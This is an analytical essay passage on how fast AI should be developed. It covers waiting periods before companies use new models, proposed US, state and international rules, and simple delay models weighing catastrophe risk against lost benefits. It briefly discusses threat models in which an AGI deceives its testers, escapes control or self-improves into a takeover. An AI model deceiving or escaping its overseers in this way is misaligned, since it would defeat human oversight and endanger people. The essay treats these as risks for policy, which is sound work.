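Requiring companies to wait before using a new model delays AI progress by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research 25% faster, a company would lose about 3 days of progress by going without it for 14 days, and 18 by going without it for 90. If the model would make research ten times faster, the company would lose about 13 and 81 days. The rule therefore has little effect at an ordinary pace of progress but a large one if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Even if a model could build its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow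 only about 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six.

As of November 2026, AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to METR findings that The Straits Times cites. That figure covers all AI help combined, so any one new model presumably adds much less, and the 14-day wait currently slows Anthropic very little.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate. After the September essay, he compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and said that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when the driver needed to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changes the 50 to 85. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would separate the start of runaway self-improvement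 from a decisive level of capability. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six legislated waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's own standard, the legislation might provide enough time, but the voluntary version wouldn't.

Critics also question Amodei's motives. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since before it had that name, agrees that companies are proceeding without enough care, but in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) he argues that sincere worry is mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. He thinks everyone involved, himself included, is prone to grandiosity and self-deception, so it is a mistake to look for the right people to control AGI. The September essay partly supports his criticism, since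 it promises developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. That makes the proposal easier for Anthropic to accept and harder for anyone behind Anthropic, particularly China, to see as neutral.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Like Andreessen, he accuses established companies of wanting rules that keep out competitors. A licence to train could exclude newcomers who can't afford the paperwork, but the rules would apply first to the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. The objection is a reason to have an independent agency apply the rules, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is advancing too fast.

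Amodei calls halting or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that people can build it safely. But he also rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and he thinks developers can influence each other even without a law. When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks the new employee to tell the companies they turned down about their reason. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that are easy to adopt and help with recruitment, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to delay its work by a year.

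Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. Parekh notes that OpenAI specifies no waiting period, enforcement or role for government. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's piece, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is harsh but hard to refute until someone specifies the first limit and who decides when to raise it.

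### Law in the United States

Most of the leading developers are American, so Congress and the president could do more than anyone else to set a common pace. President Trump has preferred to let the companies police themselves. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu, it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to possible future laws. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

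The administration argues that AI will matter more than the Industrial Revolution and that heavy regulation would stifle it and help China. Self-regulation can also change quickly as the technology does. But a company that breaks a morally binding promise faces no legal penalty, so the accord does little to reassure a developer that would slow down only if it trusted its rivals. In early November Trump told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

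Congress may try anyway. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. *National Review* was sceptical about the proposal most likely to interest Democrats. Its article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

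States can act without the president, and California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They help outsiders see what developers are doing but don't set the pace of development. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to, which would protect state experiments like these.

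SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, would limit the pace of frontier AI development. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two mechanisms, both starting in April 2027 if the bill passes. The first would cap the share of its compute that a very large developer could use for frontier research and development. The second, a lag like Amodei's, would bar the developer from using a new model to automate frontier research for a set period after finishing it. The developer could still test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work. The bill would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

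Inspectors could check total spending and compute from accounts and data-centre records. They would find it harder to check what the compute was for, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and a company would have an incentive to call it safety work. A cap on research's share of compute would also let a developer double its research whenever it doubled its chips. And a state law might lead developers to move some research elsewhere, depending on how far courts let California regulate activity outside the state.

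Some members of Congress want a ban instead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Any such law faces this serious difficulty, because a broad definition of a precursor would ban useful products, while a narrow one would let developers stop just short of it and keep improving everything else. For the new Congress, Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would overlap with the speed limit Amodei wants.

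The strongest argument for a ban comes from *The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. It argues that superintelligence would probably pursue goals its developers didn't intend, and that the expected outcome of building it with anything like current methods is human extinction. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to settle for a waiting period, because a more dangerous model would follow each wait. But people who think the risk is real but manageable, as Amodei does, can reasonably prefer to slow down and keep learning from the models that companies build.

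### Agreements between states

No national law can bind a foreign developer, and at the end of 2026 the United States and China had little groundwork for an agreement on AI. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

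Chinese officials have criticized American calls for a slowdown, but they have also become more open about the dangers of AI. According to Goertzel, Beijing denounced Amodei's September essay as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook". Their suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants to negotiate with China while continuing to restrict its supply of chips. Yet on 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements don't commit China to slowing down, but they are some evidence that people in Beijing would discuss it.

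Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of agreement such talks might aim for. The simpler kind only halts progress, which he calls "red-lighting". A more ambitious one would also let safety research continue and approve further development once it was safe enough, which he calls "green-lighting". Green-lighting would require an international body to evaluate each model, and he thinks this would be hard to do without sharing algorithms and other secrets among countries that don't trust each other. A plain halt avoids this problem at first, but if it can't last, governments soon have to decide what they will allow next.

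He also thinks a badly designed agreement could do more harm than good. It could concentrate power in whoever ran it, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Chips and ideas could also pile up under the restrictions, so that AI advanced very suddenly when they ended. He is somewhat more hopeful about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic. He still favours "building the brakes", so that governments could slow AI if the evidence of danger became stronger. He thinks opponents who admit that survival might require a slowdown, but won't prepare for one, are in effect planning to die if it does.

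MIRI researchers have proposed something similar but expect governments to have to use it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) They would then use it for a global halt that might last decades. They compare this with three other ways the world might go, and rate the risks of each:

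| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project to build AI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are judgements by people who already favoured a halt. The first row also assumes that countries build the Off Switch and keep to the halt, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult. If one country secretly broke the halt, as the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons, it might be alone at the frontier, with nobody checking its work.

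The sabotage scenario is the only one of the four in which AI slows down without much cooperation. If each country could see its rivals' projects and damage them, for example by hacking a data centre, none could expect to race ahead undisturbed. Barnett and Scher think this is plausible as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips in places that spies can find. But the developers' security would have to keep out terrorists without keeping out foreign governments, and a government that misjudged an attack could start a war. Smaller or better hidden projects would make the threat less credible and a treaty harder to verify.

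## Whether inevitability is a reason to stop, slow or speed up

Death is inevitable, but hardly anyone treats that as a reason to die sooner or to stop seeing doctors. To get from a prediction to advice, people have to add something about what they want and what they can still change. Suppose every ban on AGI eventually fails. That rules out a permanent stop, but it may leave open when AGI arrives, who builds it and how safe it is. People have drawn at least four conclusions from inevitability, and each needs a further premise:

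| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Trying to stop or slow AGI is futile | Nobody can change its timing or form in a way that matters |
| Slow down to prepare | People can delay AGI, and the extra time reduces the danger by more than it costs |
| Speed up to get the benefits sooner | Earlier benefits are worth the extra danger of having less time to prepare |
| Build it first, because others would do it worse | The builder really is safer, and its joining the race doesn't cancel the advantage |

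The premise behind futility is the fixed-path claim, so people who accept only the eventual-arrival claim can't use it.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers discussed whether inevitability makes action pointless. Cicero's *On Fate* (44 BC) describes what the Greeks called the idle argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, calling one won't help. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero remarks that anyone who followed this reasoning would do nothing all their life.

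He then gives the reply of Chrysippus, a Stoic who believed that fate governs everything. Chrysippus accepted that if fate has fixed the day of Socrates' death, Socrates will die that day whatever he does. But he thought it makes no sense to say that Laius will father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife, or that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, if a patient recovers because a doctor came, fate settled both the visit and the recovery. The mistake in the idle argument is to hold the outcome fixed while changing one of its causes.

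AGI can arrive only if someone builds it. If it arrives safely, that will probably be because people took precautions. So even if physics settled the whole future long ago, that is no reason to skip the precautions.

*On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) notes that philosophers still discuss the idle argument, and Chrysippus' reply has critics. Carneades, whom Cicero also discusses, argued that if a chain of earlier causes produces everything, nothing is in our power. Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will* quotes a modern version of this objection from the scholar Keith Seddon, who asks in what sense the patient freely called the doctor if that was fated too. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one ancient version of the idle argument as a good objection to the Stoics. But these disputes are about determinism and free will, and none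 gives a sick person a reason not to call a doctor.

Few people who call AGI inevitable are fatalists. A developer who says it is pointless to stop usually means that its rivals would carry on, and that claim needs a different reply than fatalism does.

### A model of delay

Assume that AGI is certain to arrive and that people can choose only how long to delay it. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if it arrives now. Suppose safety work reduces this at a constant rate *k*, so that after *T* years the probability is *p*·e^(−*kT*). Each year of delay also costs *c* in lost benefits, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as 1. The expected loss is

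loss = *p*·e^(−*kT*) + *cT*

At the start, waiting removes danger at a rate of *pk* and costs *c*, so delay pays only if *pk* is greater than *c*. If it is, the best delay is

*T* = ln(*pk*/*c*)/*k*

and by then the risk has fallen to *c*/*k*. The table uses *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.01, which means that a year's delay is as bad as one extra percentage point of risk.

| *k* | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk on arrival | Expected loss |
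|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | None | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 6.9 years | 10% | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 6.0 years | 3.3% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 63% | 3.0 years | 1% | 0.04 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *k*. But two people who both think AGI is certain, and who agree on the initial danger, can still disagree about whether to delay it if they assume different values of *k*. At *k* = 0.3, the best delay is about six years. At *k* = 0.05, the benefits of waiting only match the drawbacks at first and then fall below them, so no delay is worthwhile. Very fast progress also shortens the best delay, because the work is done sooner.

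A delay can be too long as well as too short. A twenty-year delay at *k* = 0.3 would remove nearly all the danger, but the lost benefits would be 0.2, as large as the original risk. Somebody could therefore support a six-year slowdown and oppose a twenty-year one without contradiction.

How much we lose by waiting depends on whom we count. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, and the people who could have lived later matter too, the loss from a year's delay is tiny by comparison. With *c* = 0.0001, the best delay at *k* = 0.3 is 21 years, and at *k* = 0.05 it rises from zero to 92 years. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

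Even then, waiting is risky, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that safe AGI might have prevented could happen in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these background dangers against the one-off danger of launching AGI. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### The case for hurrying

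Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, write that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. That alone doesn't favour hastening it. Their argument for doing so also depends on their claim that the benefits, including medical cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, will probably far outweigh the downsides.

But if AGI is coming anyway, getting it a year sooner only adds one year of benefits, and it leaves one year less for safety work. In the delay model, hurrying makes sense if *pk* is less than *c*. Barnett and colleagues don't estimate the chance of catastrophe or how fast safety work could reduce it, so their conclusion doesn't follow.

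People who would die during the wait are the exception, because a cure would come too late for them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a much more careful argument based on these deaths. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die if nothing changes.

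He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would have about 1,400 years left. In that case, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the threshold would be 33%.

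The 97% figure is easy to misuse. It compares launching now with never launching, so it is no argument against waiting a few years. For that, Bostrom has a timing model much like the one above. The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ = 1/40 before AGI and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch, and the best delay is

*T* = (1/*k*)·ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this is negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

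| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.3, his formula gives 3.3 years, compared with about six in the simpler model. The main reason is that a year of waiting does more harm in his model, where 2.5% of people die each year.

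Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for the next few years. He says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time when most come in old age. With the actual death rate in his formula, the best delay rises from 3.3 years to about seven. So even if only people alive today count, the case for hurrying is weaker than it appears from his tables.

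The results are also sensitive to other assumptions. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is zero. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, it returns to zero. The individual numbers therefore deserve little weight, but very long delays need unusual assumptions in this framework.

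### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety work to go much faster once researchers have the finished system to study.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. At these rates, the first eleven weeks with the finished system reduce the risk as much as the five years of work beforehand. If the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to skip the five years, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years with the finished system.

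That difference is an assumption, and most of the case for hurrying in this scenario depends on it. The plan also needs a pause at the end, which may not be possible, because only a developer with a lead or an agreement with its rivals is in a position to stop. Bostrom likes the idea of a front-runner using up its lead on precautions, but he admits that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months. If developers hurried and then couldn't pause, the risk in his scenario would be 20%, compared with 15.5% if they had taken the full five years and launched without a pause.

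Other critics object to the whole framework. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, some pointed out that people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many also want their children to live well and humanity to survive. Others said Bostrom had ignored outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using AI to dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but thinks it useful to work out what each plausible view implies. That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it means nobody should treat its tables as policy advice. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

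Bostrom also finds that the old and the ill have the most to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people lose less by waiting. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier date.

### What determines the value of extra time

The most important number in these models is the rate at which safety improves, which depends partly on the AI systems available to researchers. Amodei relies on this when he dismisses the idea of a pause in 2023 but supports slowing down now. He calls current AI models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

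In terms of the delay model, Amodei is claiming that *k* was low in 2023 and is much higher now. If *k* was 0.05 then and is 0.3 now, a year's delay would have cut a 20% risk to 19% in 2023 and would cut it to about 15% today. He runs an AI company, so he had a commercial reason to dislike a pause in 2023. But his explanation fits the history fairly well. Before large language models, safety researchers had no general system to experiment on, and much of their theoretical work has been of little use since.

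One problem with his reasoning is that if researchers learn more from each generation of models than from the last, there will always be a case for waiting for the next one before slowing down. The best time to slow is when models are advanced enough to learn from but can't yet cause a catastrophe. Amodei thinks that time is now, whereas Bostrom would save most of the delay until AGI exists. Bostrom's choice is riskier if an AGI could deceive its testers, escape or be stolen while they study it. He acknowledges that the world may become more dangerous around that time, but takes this as a reason to keep the pause short.

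The value of extra time also depends on how people use it. A slowdown that stopped developers from training stronger models but let researchers keep experimenting on existing ones could keep *k* high. If it also took away safety researchers' computing power, *k* might fall close to zero while the drawbacks of waiting continued. Carlsmith points out that even if AIs do the research, it still matters how long they have to do it.

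Uncertainty about *k* is a weaker argument against delay than it may seem. Suppose *k* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3, with the other numbers as before. The best fixed delay is then about 5.3 years, nearly as long as if we knew *k* was 0.3. People could do better still by starting a delay, checking whether the danger was falling, and ending it early if it wasn't. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model. The best plan then has no fixed launch date, and developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. He stresses that this works only if the people in charge act on the results.

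### Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump

If governments stopped large training runs while companies kept making chips and researchers kept improving algorithms, unused capacity would build up, which is called an overhang. If available computing power doubled every year, developers would have eight times as much after a three-year pause and might make three years' progress in a few months. Bostrom worries that such a jump would be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because the world would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

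A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* describes a milder version, in which progress partly catches up after a pause. Powerful AI still arrives later, but the critical period just before its arrival is shorter. For example, a pause might add a year now, when *k* is 0.1, and remove half a year near the end, when *k* is 0.3. AGI would arrive six months later, and the risk would be about 5% higher, say 21% instead of 20%.

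The overhang objection is strongest where the case for delay is already weak, because a smaller reduction in risk is easier to cancel out. In the delay model with *k* = 0.3, a six-year delay reduces the risk from 20% to 3.3%, and an overhang would have to more than quadruple the remaining risk to wipe out the net gain. With *k* = 0.1, the best delay leaves a risk of 10%, and increasing that by about a third would wipe out the net gain.

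Governments could also reduce the overhang by limiting how many chips companies install during a pause, or by letting training runs grow only gradually afterwards. A pause might reduce demand for chips on its own, but probably not by much, because companies would still need chips to serve customers. Improvements in algorithms are harder to limit. Slowing development instead of pausing it would avoid some of the problem, because developers would keep using new capacity as it appeared and the world would keep adapting.

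An overhang is one of more than a dozen ways Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If it exempts national security, AI research may move to the military. A moratorium meant to be brief could also become permanent, though anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable can't consistently worry about a permanent halt.

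### If we don't, someone else will

Developers often defend their work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did the work but says, correctly, that an equally able person would take the job instead.

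Glover accepted that if refusing the job really changes nothing, it is hard to object to it because of its consequences, though people may still refuse because they don't want to be the one who does it. But he thought people are too quick to treat a small difference as none. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits steal the lunches of a hundred villagers, each bandit taking one bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm.

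Stopping one AGI project can delay AGI even if someone else would eventually build it. Suppose five projects work independently and each has a constant success rate of 0.1 a year. Their combined rate is 0.5, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/0.5 = 2 years. If one project stops, the rate falls to 0.4 and the expected wait rises to 2.5 years. Someone else still builds AGI, but on average half a year later. If the project that stopped had a thousand equally important employees, each would account for about four hours of that delay, which is easy to dismiss as nothing.

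The same calculation gives a delay of five years if one of two projects stops, but about ten days if one of twenty does. Replaceability, the degree to which others would do the work instead, therefore depends heavily on how many capable projects there are. It also depends on what happens to the staff, chips and customers of the one that stops. In the five-project case, if half of its contribution passes to the other four, the expected wait is only 2.2 years, and if all of it does, there is no delay. But its departure might also make the race less intense. If each remaining project's rate then fell from 0.1 to 0.09, the wait would be 2.8 years.

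A developer may reply that it should stay because it is more careful than its rivals. Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* quotes Anthropic's June 2026 warning about what could happen "if a slowdown simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". This is the most serious argument for building first, and the five-project example can be used to test it.

Suppose that, if AGI were launched today, the chance of catastrophe would be 10% with the careful developer's system and 20% with anyone else's, and that both fall at the rate *k* = 0.3. Suppose also that each project is equally likely to finish first. Averaged over all possible arrival dates, the chance of catastrophe is 11.3% if the careful developer stays and 11.4% if it leaves. If it stays, everyone has half a year less for safety work, which almost exactly offsets the benefit of its safer system.

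Small changes in these assumptions can change whether staying or leaving is safer. If the careful developer's initial risk were 15%, staying would give a risk of 11.9%, so it would do better to leave. If safety improved at only *k* = 0.05, staying would be clearly better in the original case, with a risk of 16.4% against 17.8% for leaving. If leaving calmed the race as described above, it would reduce the risk to 10.9%. These figures leave out the harm from delay, which would favour staying. So "others would do it worse" justifies staying only if the developer is much safer than its rivals and doesn't speed them up much. In the earlier two-developer game too, one side's choice to race could make racing the other side's best reply.

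Every developer can also make this claim about itself. Amodei says Anthropic's strategy is to influence rivals by example, which he thinks works better when the company is ahead. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. Whether Anthropic has reduced the danger overall depends on whether its influence on rivals outweighs that acceleration, and it is hardly an impartial judge of this. Outside evaluators could help by comparing developers' precautions, but it would be much harder for them to estimate how fast the rest of the field would have moved without Anthropic.

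### Changing the order

Slowing all research isn't always safer. Suppose a dangerous technology is five years away and the defence against it is seven years away, leaving people exposed for two years. Halving the speed of all research would push the arrival times to ten and fourteen years, doubling the exposure to four years. Doubling the speed would cut the exposure to one year. Bringing only the defence forward by two years, or delaying only the dangerous technology by two years, would eliminate the exposure.

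That is the reasoning behind differential technological development, the policy of developing defences before threats. The delay model includes a version of it, since safety work continues while AGI is delayed. If the delay held back both equally, *k* would be zero and no delay would be worthwhile.

The same research often both adds to the danger from AI and helps defend against it. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or misused AI, and a model that finds security flaws can help attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first. Developers can still choose who gets a model first, for example by letting defenders use it to fix their systems before a general release. They can also put more money and computing power into work that mainly helps defence, such as monitoring AI agents.

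People can also make waiting for AGI less deadly by developing longevity medicine first. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion complained that Bostrom had treated progress in biotechnology as a side issue, although it might save many of the same lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that longevity medicine would make a longer delay optimal. He calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait fifty years for AGI with less risk of death than ten years carries at today's rates. Progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but he thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.
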